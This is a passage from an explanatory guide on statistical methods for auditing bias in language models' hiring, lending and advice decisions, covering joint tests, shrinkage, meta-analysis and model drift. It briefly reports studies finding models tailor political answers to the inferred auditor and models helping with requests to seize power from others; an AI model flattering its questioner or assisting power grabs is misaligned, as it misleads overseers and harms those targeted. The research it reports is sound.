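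The hiring ratings need different wording: "The models probably favoured Black applicants slightly, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and an advantage above 0.084 points is unlikely." The lending and triage rankings are inconclusive.

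## When do many small differences make a systematic pattern?

Thirteen of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues audited approved candidates with Black names slightly more often than candidates with White names. Most of the gaps were below one percentage point, and four of the thirteen were too small to distinguish from zero. The agreement among models looks like stronger evidence than any single gap, but how much stronger depends on whether the fourteen results are independent and whether the claim is about these models or about models in general.

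### Counting directions

A sign test counts the direction of each gap and ignores its size. If every model were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, fourteen models could produce 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely patterns. All the models agree in two of these patterns, and all but one agree in 28. The probability of a split at least as one-sided as 13 to 1 is therefore 30/16,384 (p = 0.002).

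But the models are not independent, because they all received the same profiles, names and prompt. If a few of the Black names happened to suggest a wealthier background, for example, every model might respond in the same way. Models also learn from overlapping text, and some of these fourteen come from the same developer.

Suppose each model's lean is its own random number minus a random number that all the models share, with all the numbers drawn from the same distribution. Any two models' leans then have a correlation of 0.5. A model leans towards Black names when its own number is larger than the shared one. The shared number is equally likely to hold any rank among the fifteen numbers, so the count of models leaning towards Black names is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14. Four of those fifteen counts (0, 1, 13 and 14) are at least as one-sided as the observed split, so a split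 this one-sided would happen 27% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the leans were independent.

Nobody has measured the real correlation between these models, but an auditor can at least count the eight developers instead of the models. If the auditor averages the gaps within each developer, seven lean towards Black names and one, OpenAI, leans towards White names by 0.30 points because of GPT-3.5-turbo. Seven out of eight gives p = 0.07. If the auditor instead uses the direction of most of each developer's models, all eight lean towards Black names, which gives p = 0.008. Both rules are reasonable, so it is better to choose one before seeing the results.

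The sign test also gives equal weight to Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.01 points and GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points. Fourteen gaps of 0.01 points, all in the same direction, would give a smaller p-value than the real data.

### Joint tests

A joint test uses all the results to test one hypothesis. The most informative kind estimates an average gap with the model as a random effect:

gap of model m = β + u_m + e_m

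Here β is the average gap over the population of models, u_m is the difference between model m's true gap and β, and e_m is sampling error. If τ is the standard deviation of u_m, s is the typical standard error for a single model, and M is the number of models, the standard error of the average gap is √[(τ² + s²)/M].

The fourteen racial gaps average −0.58 points. If the claim covers only these fourteen models, τ is not needed, and the 95% interval is about −0.67 to −0.49, assuming independent sampling errors. If the models are a sample from a wider population, the interval is −1.21 to +0.05 and p is 0.07. On average, the fourteen models clearly favoured Black names under this prompt, but the evidence that models in general do so falls just short of the usual threshold.

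GPT-3.5-turbo causes much of the difference. Without it, the average is −0.79 and the wider interval runs from −1.27 to −0.31, which supports a claim about models released since 2024. If the auditor chose the 2024 cutoff after seeing which model was the exception, the claim needs confirmation on new models. The calculation also assumes that the panel resembles independent draws from the population, which is only roughly true of popular models chosen for convenience.

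Combining p-values requires less information. Stouffer's method converts each one-sided p-value into a z, adds the z values and divides by the square root of their number. Five independent tests with p = 0.10 each have a z of 1.28, which combine to 2.87, or p = 0.002. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2, which gives p = 0.011 for the same five tests. Both methods assume independent tests. A rejection shows that at least one of the five gaps is real, but not how many or which ones. If the auditor combines two-sided p-values, the result can be significant even when the gaps point in different directions.

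In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. For counterfactual pairs, the auditor randomly chooses whether to swap the two names in each pair, and each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The test assumes no particular shape for the data's distribution, but it assumes that the shuffled units are independent.

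What a rejection supports therefore depends on the unit being permuted. Swapping names within one model's pairs tests only that model. To test for a lean among models, the auditor has to reverse the signs of whole model gaps, in every combination. For the fourteen models, about 1,070 of the 16,384 possible sign patterns give an average at least as far from zero as −0.58, so p is about 0.065. This is close to the random-effects result but far from the sign test's 0.002, because the one model with a gap in the opposite direction has the second-largest gap in the panel, and the sign test ignores size.

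*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used the method at both levels to test whether six models' political answers depend on who seems to be asking. Six models allow only 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.03. When the study instead reversed signs independently for 2,910 combinations of model and question, none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real result. The study treats the second test only as a sanity check, which is right because asking each model more questions doesn't increase the number of models.

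### Signed and unsigned bias

Suppose one model favours women by two points and another favours men by two points. The average signed gap is zero, and the average unsigned gap is two points. The signed average shows whether the models lean in the same direction, which matters for people who deal with many different models. Someone who will deal with only one model has more reason to care about the unsigned average, which shows how far a typical model departs from equal treatment.

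An unsigned measure is positive on average even when a model has no bias. Each discordant pair is then equally likely to go either way, but the pairs rarely split exactly in half. With four discordant pairs, the direction of disagreement, (b − c)/(b + c), has an average absolute value of 0.375. With n pairs, the average is roughly √[2/(πn)], or 0.08 for a hundred pairs. An auditor who reports an unsigned average without subtracting this amount will find bias in every model, especially in models with few discordant pairs.

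Guey and colleagues compared religion, gender and race in emergency calls by the mean absolute gap in priority levels. This measure is above zero even for an unbiased model, unless the model's answers never vary. It also ignores the direction of the gaps, so they separately calculated the correlation between each model's gaps in English and in Mandarin to see whether the direction held.

### Requests for help with taking power

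*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of bias in 24 models, twelve from American developers and twelve from Chinese ones. It used three types of requests for advice on shifting power, 576 in total. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, another party loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else. For example, one user who has just finished a doctorate wants to be appointed to a new post that would replace the vote of an archive's contributors. Another 192 control requests shift no power but contain other material that models might refuse, such as dark fiction.

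The models responded to 495,936 requests in all, and another language model classified each response as a refusal or not. On 60 responses that people had also labelled, its classification matched the majority human label 88% of the time.

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often (23.6% on average), disempowerment less often (14.5%) and self-empowerment least often (3.1%), a pattern consistent enough to identify without an elaborate test.

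Martorell and colleagues found subtler geopolitical biases by sending each request in two versions. In one, the user came from China or a Chinese ally and the other party, the target, came from the United States or an American ally. The second version swapped the nationalities. Refusal rates differed between the versions by at most 1.7 percentage points. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that models refused less when the target was on the American side.

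| Requests | Unsigned direction of disagreement, minus chance (95% interval) | Signed effect, as an odds ratio of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | 1.18 (1.01 to 1.37) |
| Disempowerment | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.22) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) |
| Power grabbing | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.88 (0.77 to 1.01) |
| All three types | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) | 0.91 (0.81 to 1.02) |
| Control | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18) |

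On average, a model changed its verdict on 134 of the power-shifting requests. With that many changes, chance alone produces an unsigned direction of about 0.07, so an excess of 0.14 over chance corresponds to a split of roughly 81 to 53. The signed effect over all three types is not significant, partly because self-empowerment points the opposite way from the other two, so they offset each other in the average. Models were more likely to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side. American and Chinese models leaned the same way, so favouring the home country doesn't explain the result.

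The control is a weak comparison because it had only 37 changed verdicts per model, and the excess over chance is smaller when there are fewer changes, even if the real bias is the same. Martorell and colleagues therefore compared it with one type of request at a time, since each type has as many requests as the control. The excess was larger than in the control by 0.13 for disempowerment and 0.11 for power grabbing, both significant, but by only 0.04 for self-empowerment. They also swapped pairs of neutral countries as a check. These countries differed from request to request, so any preferences should have cancelled out, and the excess was −0.004.

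The result is less secure when the United States and China are analyzed separately from their allies. The unsigned bias was then significant only for the United States and China, and the signed effect for disempowerment was significant only for the allies.

The bias against AI agents is a clearer case of models leaning the same way. When the researchers rewrote power-shifting requests so that the user was an AI agent, 23 of the 24 models leaned towards refusing the agent, with an average direction of 0.47. Models also refused agents more in the control, but the direction there was only 0.19.

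Language gave the opposite result. Averaged over models, refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most five points within any type of request. Within single models the differences were much larger:

| Model | Least refused language | Most refused language |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | French, 6.1% | Swahili, 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | English, 11.8% | French, 27.6% |
| Hy3 | German, 5.0% | English, 19.8% |
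| MiniMax M3 | Swahili, 19.6% | Chinese, 35.1% |

Some language always has the highest rate, so this range would be positive by chance even without bias. Martorell and colleagues estimated the chance range by shuffling each model's eight verdicts on a request among the eight languages. For Ling, shuffling gave an average range of 3.5 points, while the real range was 20.0. The range was larger than chance would explain in 20 of the 22 models they tested, after leaving out two whose Swahili answers were unusable. But the ranking of the languages varied widely between models, so the biases cancelled in the average. For example, French speakers are at a disadvantage with DeepSeek but at an advantage with Ling. The control requests showed similar ranges, so the language bias is not specific to requests about power.

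Weighting models by how much people use them can show a difference that doesn't appear when every model counts equally. When weighted by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the models refused requests involving power grabs more often in Hindi and French than in English. But GPT-5.6 Luna had 40% of the weight, and without it the difference disappeared for Hindi and shrank for French, so the finding describes that model more than the panel as a whole.

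### A zero average among employers

The field experiment by Kline and colleagues shows how an average can hide a pattern. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each of 108 companies, usually sending eight applications per job, which let them measure how much companies differ.

The estimated gaps vary more than the real ones because each estimate contains sampling error. The researchers corrected for this extra variation by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates.

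| Comparison | Average gap in contact rates | Standard deviation between companies |
|---|---|---|
| White minus Black names | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Male minus female names | about 0 | 2.7 points |

Gender made no difference on average, but gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did. Tests rejected the hypothesis that no company discriminated against men and, with a borderline result (p = 0.05), the hypothesis that none discriminated against women. The data on race were consistent with every company either favouring White names or treating the two groups alike. A fifth of the companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

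A joint test can detect such a pattern without showing which companies are responsible. If no company discriminated by gender, about five of the 108 would have p-values below 0.05. Fourteen had p-values that low, which is 3.8 standard deviations more than expected if the companies are independent. But at a false discovery rate of 5%, Kline and colleagues could identify only one company that discriminated by gender.

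For race, they identified 23 companies, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.026 or less. If all 108 companies were unbiased, about 2.8 would meet that threshold by chance. The distribution of p-values suggested that at most 39% of the companies were unbiased, which lowers the expected number of false findings to 1.1. A version based on permutation tests identified 35 companies, but it tests a stricter hypothesis, that race influenced none of a company's decisions.

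Averages can also hide variation inside a company. A two-point gap could mean that Black applicants fare slightly worse at every job, or much worse at a few. If the average gap is Δ and the standard deviation between jobs is σ, the share of jobs that discriminate is at least Δ²/(σ² + Δ²). Kline and colleagues put this minimum at 7% of all jobs, and at 20% of jobs in the 23 companies. Similarly, a two-point gap in a language model's decisions could come from a small shift on every résumé or from reversed decisions on one résumé in fifty, and only repeated runs of each résumé can distinguish the two.

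### Empirical Bayes shrinkage

*Empirical Bayes* methods are a form of partial pooling that uses the data to decide how far to pull each estimate towards the group's average. The simplest version is:

shrunken gap = w × estimated gap + (1 − w) × average gap, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between members, corrected for sampling error, and s is the standard error of the estimate. A precise estimate has a w near 1, so it hardly changes.

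The most biased company in the experiment, a car dealer, had an estimated racial gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. This formula lowers the estimate to about 5.5 points. Kline and colleagues preferred a fuller method that estimates the shape of the distribution as well as its spread. They found a long tail of heavily biased companies, which made a very large gap more believable, so their method lowered the dealer's estimate only to 8.4 points. As a test, they predicted gaps from the first three rounds of applications, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the underlying gaps in the last two.

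An auditor can treat models in the same way. Across the fourteen models, τ is about 1.1 points. The standard error for Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.25, so its gap shrinks only slightly, from −3.01 to −2.9. With 1,000 pairs instead of 24,024, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and the same estimate would shrink to −1.6. The method is therefore most useful when an audit divides its pairs among many tasks, for instance fifty tasks with a few hundred pairs each.

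Shrinkage assumes that nothing known in advance sets any member apart from the group. It makes little sense to pull the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo towards an average of models released up to three years later. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) handled a similar problem among employers by also using each company's industry, which explained more than half of the variation in racial gaps. For models, the release date or the developer could be used in the same way, but fourteen models are too few to estimate such effects well.

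The report card also graded 97 named companies instead of ranking them, and gave two companies different grades only if the evidence was strong enough. The method counted putting a pair in the wrong order four times as heavily as putting it in the right order, so for a single pair it required 80% confidence in the order. This produced three grades for race, with an expected 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. White applicants' advantage in contact rates averaged 24% at companies with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. Audits that rank models by gaps of a few tenths of a point would do better to grade them. Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash, with racial gaps of −0.40 and −0.37 points, would share a grade.

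### From one prompt to a class of models

"Systematic" can describe a pattern in one model's answers to one prompt or a tendency of language models in general. Each wider claim needs evidence from tests that vary something the tests for the narrower claim held fixed, such as the prompt or the model.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model favours a group on these inputs, under this prompt | A signed gap from counterfactual pairs, with an interval that excludes zero |
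| This model favours the group in this task | The same direction across new inputs, several names per group and several wordings, with a standard error that allows for all three |
| Some models in this panel favour the group | A joint test, or individual tests corrected for their number |
| These models favour the group on average | A pooled signed estimate, reported with the spread between models |
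| Models of this kind tend to favour the group | An interval that treats models as a sample, allowance for shared developers and materials, and confirmation on models outside the panel |
| The tendency holds across tasks | Separate estimates for several tasks, including some that the original auditors did not choose |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the audit by Gao and colleagues easily meets the first standard but not the second, because it used only one prompt. The results for the thirteen later models come close to meeting the fifth standard, but all thirteen were tested with the same names and instruction. Another audit with different names and wordings would add more to the evidence than testing ten more models on the same materials.

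Unlike the claims in the table, "all models favour the group" is false if there is even one clear exception, and GPT-3.5-turbo is one. When an audit finds no clear exception, the auditor can report at most that the data are consistent with a common direction, as Kline and colleagues did for race.

Few audits test the last claim. Vohra and Ravikiran tested it by checking whether the pattern seen in charitable aid also appeared in three other areas. The rating advantage was in the same direction but about half the published size, and the ranking results for lending and triage were inconclusive.

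## Why do audits disagree, and can their results be combined?

At least three research teams have tested how GPT-3.5 screens job applicants, and they disagree about whom it favours. Gao and colleagues found that it approved men and candidates with White names more often. The other two teams found that it scored women higher, and reached different results on race. Audits of later models also conflict. Many of these audits measured different things, so an average of their results may not describe any of them.

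### Four audits side by side

Gaebler and colleagues had eight models, all available by April 2024, rate real applications for teaching jobs in Texas with the names changed. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each résumé random qualifications and one name, so the groups were equally qualified only on average.

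In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) made 20 models choose between two people. The chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, in twelve scenarios and lost something, such as a job, in twelve others. Each pair appeared twice, with the gender or ethnic labels swapped. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to hiring prompts, and Keita and colleagues summarise their result.

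| Audit | Output | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women moderately higher | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally higher than White ones |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women 0.45 points higher | Black candidates 0.07 points lower than White ones |
| Rozado | Choice of one person from two, when being chosen is good | Women chosen 56.4% of the time | White candidates chosen slightly less often |
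| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision | Women favoured, by up to 12 percentage points | Black candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |

The small racial gap that An and colleagues found is an average of two opposite gaps. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, White women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher, so Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women. An audit that used only men's names would have found a penalty for Black applicants, while one that used only women's names would have found an advantage.

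About 35% of the résumés reached a pass mark of 80. At that mark, Black men passed 1.4 percentage points less often than White men, and Black women passed 1.7 points more often. The version of the study published in *PNAS Nexus* added GPT-4o and three other models. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

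Rozado calls the ethnic difference in his audit extremely small. Most models showed no significant difference individually, but the pooled decisions did, with a Cramér's V of 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. If V compares the selection rates of the four ethnic groups, and the three other groups were chosen equally often, models chose White candidates in about 47% of the comparisons that included them and candidates from the other groups in about 51%. This gap is small for a forced choice, where a slight preference can decide many close comparisons.

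### Models, tasks and cues

The age of the models explains some of the conflict. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which match résumés to jobs by comparing lists of numbers. HR Dive reported that these models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases, but women's names in only 11%. Most later chat models lean the other way. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest that training meant to correct bias may be the cause.

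Audits can disagree even about the same version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of hiring that both used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

The task can also change the result. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes, although GPT-3.5 gave the same group the highest scores in the hiring audit by An and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more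 aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. A model could do this and still rate Black job applicants slightly higher, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

In Rozado's audit, the preference for women almost vanished when being chosen meant a layoff, eviction or similar loss. The models picked men for 51.3% of these losses, compared with the roughly 56% expected if they had favoured women equally in both kinds of scenario. An auditor who tested only promotions would therefore have disagreed with one who tested only layoffs, even though both were testing the same 20 models. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that the framing of the task and gendered language in job descriptions may also change the direction of a gender gap. The format of the answer might do the same, although the reversal between rating and ranking reported for charitable aid did not reappear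 in hiring.

Some audits state a person's group, while others leave the model to infer it from a name. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but kept the names, the share of women chosen fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. When he removed the line stating ethnicity, the ethnic difference disappeared. This may mean that the models responded less to the names, or that the names conveyed ethnicity less clearly than gender.

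Names also convey more than race. *AgentFairBench* asked several models what its names suggested. One model classified 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while Qwen classified none of them that way. No model classified a White-coded name as lower status. A racial gap in such an audit could therefore be partly a class gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring it in a decision, so an auditor has to measure the decision itself.

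Adding realistic context to a prompt can undo a safeguard that works without it. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias failed once they added such context. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the gaps they had found depended on their particular set-up. They reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back, removed the interview transcripts, and replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The gaps changed only modestly, but the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

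### Order effects in paired choices

The models Rozado tested chose the first person listed in 57.2% of the favourable gender comparisons, so order affected the choices about as much as gender did. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, found that the direction of this effect depends on the quality of the résumés. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare résumés in four quality tiers. The models favoured the first candidate when both résumés were strong and the second when both were weak, although the preference switched at different tiers in different models.

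A strong order effect can hide a preference between candidates. In pairs of a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. These figures imply that women won from the less favoured position in about 6% of all choices and men in about 1%. The researchers deliberately selected résumés so similar that order could change the winner, so order would probably matter less between clearly unequal candidates.

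Yin and colleagues explain the masking with an example. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5.0 and candidate B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, the first candidate always wins. If the auditor tests both orders equally often, A and B each win half the time, so the results show no preference. Now suppose a higher temperature adds random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first candidate's value. B then wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall. Two auditors whose methods differ only in temperature could therefore disagree about whether the same model prefers B.

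The same study found that models can prefer some names over others within one group. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, though the researchers had selected both as ordinary names of White American men. The study compared 30 names, so this pair may be an extreme case. But an audit with one or two names per group could easily mistake such a preference for racial bias.

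### Averaging studies whose true effects differ

A *random-effects meta-analysis* averages estimates from several studies while allowing the true effect to differ between them. All the estimates must first be on one scale. For yes-or-no decisions, raw gaps in percentage points work if approval rates are similar, and log odds ratios are usually better if they differ. For ratings on different scales, the analyst can divide each gap by the standard deviation between applicants. Published values of d often use a different divisor. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, reports values above 2.0 and attributes the highest partly to models that gave almost identical ratings each time.

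The model has the same form as the one for a panel of language models in the previous section, with studies in place of the models:

estimate yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true gap over all settings like those studied, τ is again the standard deviation of the true gaps around that average, and sᵢ is the standard error of study i. Each study gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

The pooled mean is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, and its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ. If τ is zero, a study with half the standard error gets four times the weight. As τ grows, the weights become more equal, because even a very large study covers only one setting.

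The five studies in this example are invented. Positive gaps favour women.

| Study | Gap in points | Standard error | Weight if τ were zero | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.6 | 0.6 | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| B | +2.0 | 0.4 | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| C | +1.4 | 0.3 | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| D | +0.9 | 0.2 | 48.6% | 23.8% |
| E | −0.1 | 0.4 | 12.2% | 19.6% |

A common way to estimate τ starts with Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the mean, divided by its squared standard error. For this step, the mean uses the weights for τ = 0. If all five true gaps were equal, Q would average 4, one less than the number of studies. Here it is 22.3. With vᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and k studies,

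τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σvᵢ − Σvᵢ²/Σvᵢ] = 18.3/35.2 = 0.52

so τ is 0.72 points. The pooled gap is 1.29 points with a standard error of 0.37, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 2.00. A stricter method for small numbers of studies gives 0.06 to 2.51, which also excludes zero.

The confidence interval describes only the average. A *prediction interval* estimates where the true gap in a new, similar setting would lie:

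pooled mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With five studies, t is usually 3.18, and the prediction interval runs from −1.3 to +3.9 points. The average gap favours women, but the next employer's system could favour either sex. Much of the interval's width comes from having only five studies. If the mean and τ were known exactly, the range would be −0.1 to +2.7 points, and only about 4% of settings would favour men. An employer interested in one particular system should look at the prediction interval first, then audit that system.

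### When a pooled result misleads

Pooling makes sense when studies address nearly the same question, such as whether similar models favour women when they approve applicants for similar jobs. An analyst should not average the hiring scores from An and colleagues with the advice from Salinas and colleagues, because the result might be close to zero even though each study found a clear difference. Signed gaps should not be combined with flip rates either. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, but such figures don't show which gender did better. Pooling results from GPT-3.5 with results from 2026 models also doesn't help an employer choosing a system today.

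An audit that tests 14 models with three prompts and compares both race and gender produces 84 effects. A meta-analysis that treats these as separate studies will give that audit's names and résumés far too much influence. The analyst should pool race and gender separately. For each, the simplest solution is to average the effects within each audit first, with a standard error that accounts for their correlation. A multilevel model instead keeps the individual effects and adds one random term for the audit and another for each effect within it.

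Selective publication is harder to correct. Statistically significant estimates of a small gap tend to be too large, so if journals publish only those, pooling more of them will narrow the confidence interval around an overestimate.

Bias audits can also appear to disagree because a significant result in either direction can be newsworthy. If the true gap were zero, every audit had a standard error of 0.5 points, and only significant results were published, about half of the published results would favour each group, by an average of 1.2 points. The pooled mean would be correct, but the estimate of τ would be far too large, and readers would see contradictions produced by chance. The main gender results from An and colleagues and from Rozado are too precise for this explanation, but it could still apply to smaller audits or to results that a team selected from many prompts.

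A funnel plot can help detect selection. It plots each estimate against its standard error, and small studies should scatter evenly around the average of the large ones. If journals reject null results and results in one direction, one side of the plot is empty. If they reject only null results, the gap is in the middle, and the usual tests for an uneven plot can miss it. With fewer than about ten studies, both patterns are hard to recognise.

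Quantitative syntheses of model audits are hard to find. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, began with 863 articles and kept 24 studies, which differed so much that the reviewers summarised them in words instead of pooling their results. One study found no discernible gender bias when GPT-4 and Google Bard recognised emotions, while another found significant gender bias in recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5. Research on human employers is further ahead, and Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020.

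Some audits pool results across the models they test. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated τ at 0.02 standard deviations for the racial gap in hiring ratings and zero for rankings, which suggests that their five models hardly differed. But five models are too few to estimate τ well, and because all five received the same profiles and names, the estimate doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other materials.

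### The same audit thirteen months later

Audits can also disagree because they were run at different times. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran one audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. Each model played an investor who read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founder had one of 36 names, which signalled gender and one of six origins. The founder had also attended one of six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times per pitch.

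Facchini found that founders from elite universities received more money on the main pitch, for a language-learning tool, in all 16 model-runs, which covered ten models from five providers. The premium ranged from d = 0.17 to d = 0.88. This preference was useful because it was large enough to track, and Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair.

Only one of the four models from September 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts, and the premium fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. (On a logarithmic scale, d fell from 0.44 to 0.34.) A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so the change over a year was much larger than over a few weeks.

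The evidence for this particular fall is mixed. The fall was significant when Facchini treated each answer as independent (p = 0.029 after correction), but not when the analysis clustered answers by founder name (p = 0.084 before correction and 0.585 after). A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country, showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The test can't show why it changed. The 2025 responses don't identify the model that produced them, and OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed how it ran it.

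The premium persisted in the newer models but took a different form. Elite founders were 7 percentage points more likely to receive funding with DeepSeek's 2025 model and 33 points more likely with its successor. Among funded founders, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

Changes in d could also be misleading. Between two Mistral models, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap shrank from about €24,000 to €20,000, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. The gap for Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled in five weeks, from about €37,000 to €71,000, although the model's name stayed the same. Its d rose only from 0.71 to 0.88 because the amounts also became more varied. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so can't tell whether Claude's change was lasting.

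In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and pooled the 36 results. The average premium was d = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.56), and the variance between results (τ²) was 0.046. The implied prediction interval is about 0.05 to 0.93, so a new, similar combination of model and pitch would probably also show a premium, but that premium could be trivial or very large. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 36 results come from only six models. If all the real variation lay between models, the standard error would be about 0.09 instead of 0.04.

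The elite premium found in 2025 still had the same direction 13 months later, but its size no longer reliably predicted the premium in any particular model. We can't infer a fixed period of validity from this, because providers decide when models change. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the old name kept working.

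An employer should therefore repeat an audit whenever the provider announces a change, and run smaller checks in between to catch unannounced changes. Comparing runs requires a record of the exact prompts and of the model version that produced each response. It also requires larger runs, because the difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of a single run. With 6% of pairs discordant, detecting a one-point change takes about 9,400 pairs in each run, twice as many as detecting a one-point gap in a single run.

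## When does a small effect matter in practice?

A gap of one or two percentage points hardly affects any single decision. It can still matter if a system makes millions of such decisions, if the same person faces them repeatedly, or if only the highest scorers succeed. Psychologists argued about all three cases long before anyone audited a language model. Whether the gap matters usually depends on facts that an audit does not measure.

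### Skill in a single time at bat

In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) calculated how much skill affects whether a professional baseball player gets a hit. He used the share of variance explained, a common measure of a factor's importance. Players' batting averages had a mean of about 0.270 and a standard deviation of about 0.025. A single attempt either succeeds or fails, so its variance is 0.270 × 0.730, or 0.197. Differences in skill contribute 0.025², or 0.000625, which is about 0.3% of the total. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to estimate the figure, the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

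Skill matters in baseball because luck averages out over the hundreds of times each player bats. With Abelson's figures and 500 attempts per player, skill would explain about 61% of the variance in season averages. Abelson concluded that an effect explaining a tiny share of variance deserves attention if that share is reliably above zero and the effect has many chances to accumulate.

The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to importance for any yes-or-no outcome. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page for statistics students, gives the example of aspirin, which roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained only 0.11% of the variance. Names explained about 0.14% of the variance in GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring decisions. James Hanley, a biostatistician who drafted a reply to Abelson in 1986, found such small shares less paradoxical than Abelson did, because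 single yes-or-no outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

### Many people, or one person many times

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person associates, for example, a racial group with good or bad qualities. Two reviews found average correlations of 0.24 and 0.15 between racial IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour or judgements. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) argued that even the lower figure could mean serious discrimination, because a small effect can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) made a similar case for psychology in general, calling a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential over time.

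Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, replied that all the reviews show IAT scores to be poor predictors of discrimination, and that the societal significance of the small effects is unknown. Part of this dispute doesn't apply to model audits, because a correlation with the IAT shows how well a test identifies the people who discriminate, whereas a name-swap audit measures the effect of the name itself. But an auditor who says that a small gap will accumulate still has to show how that would happen.

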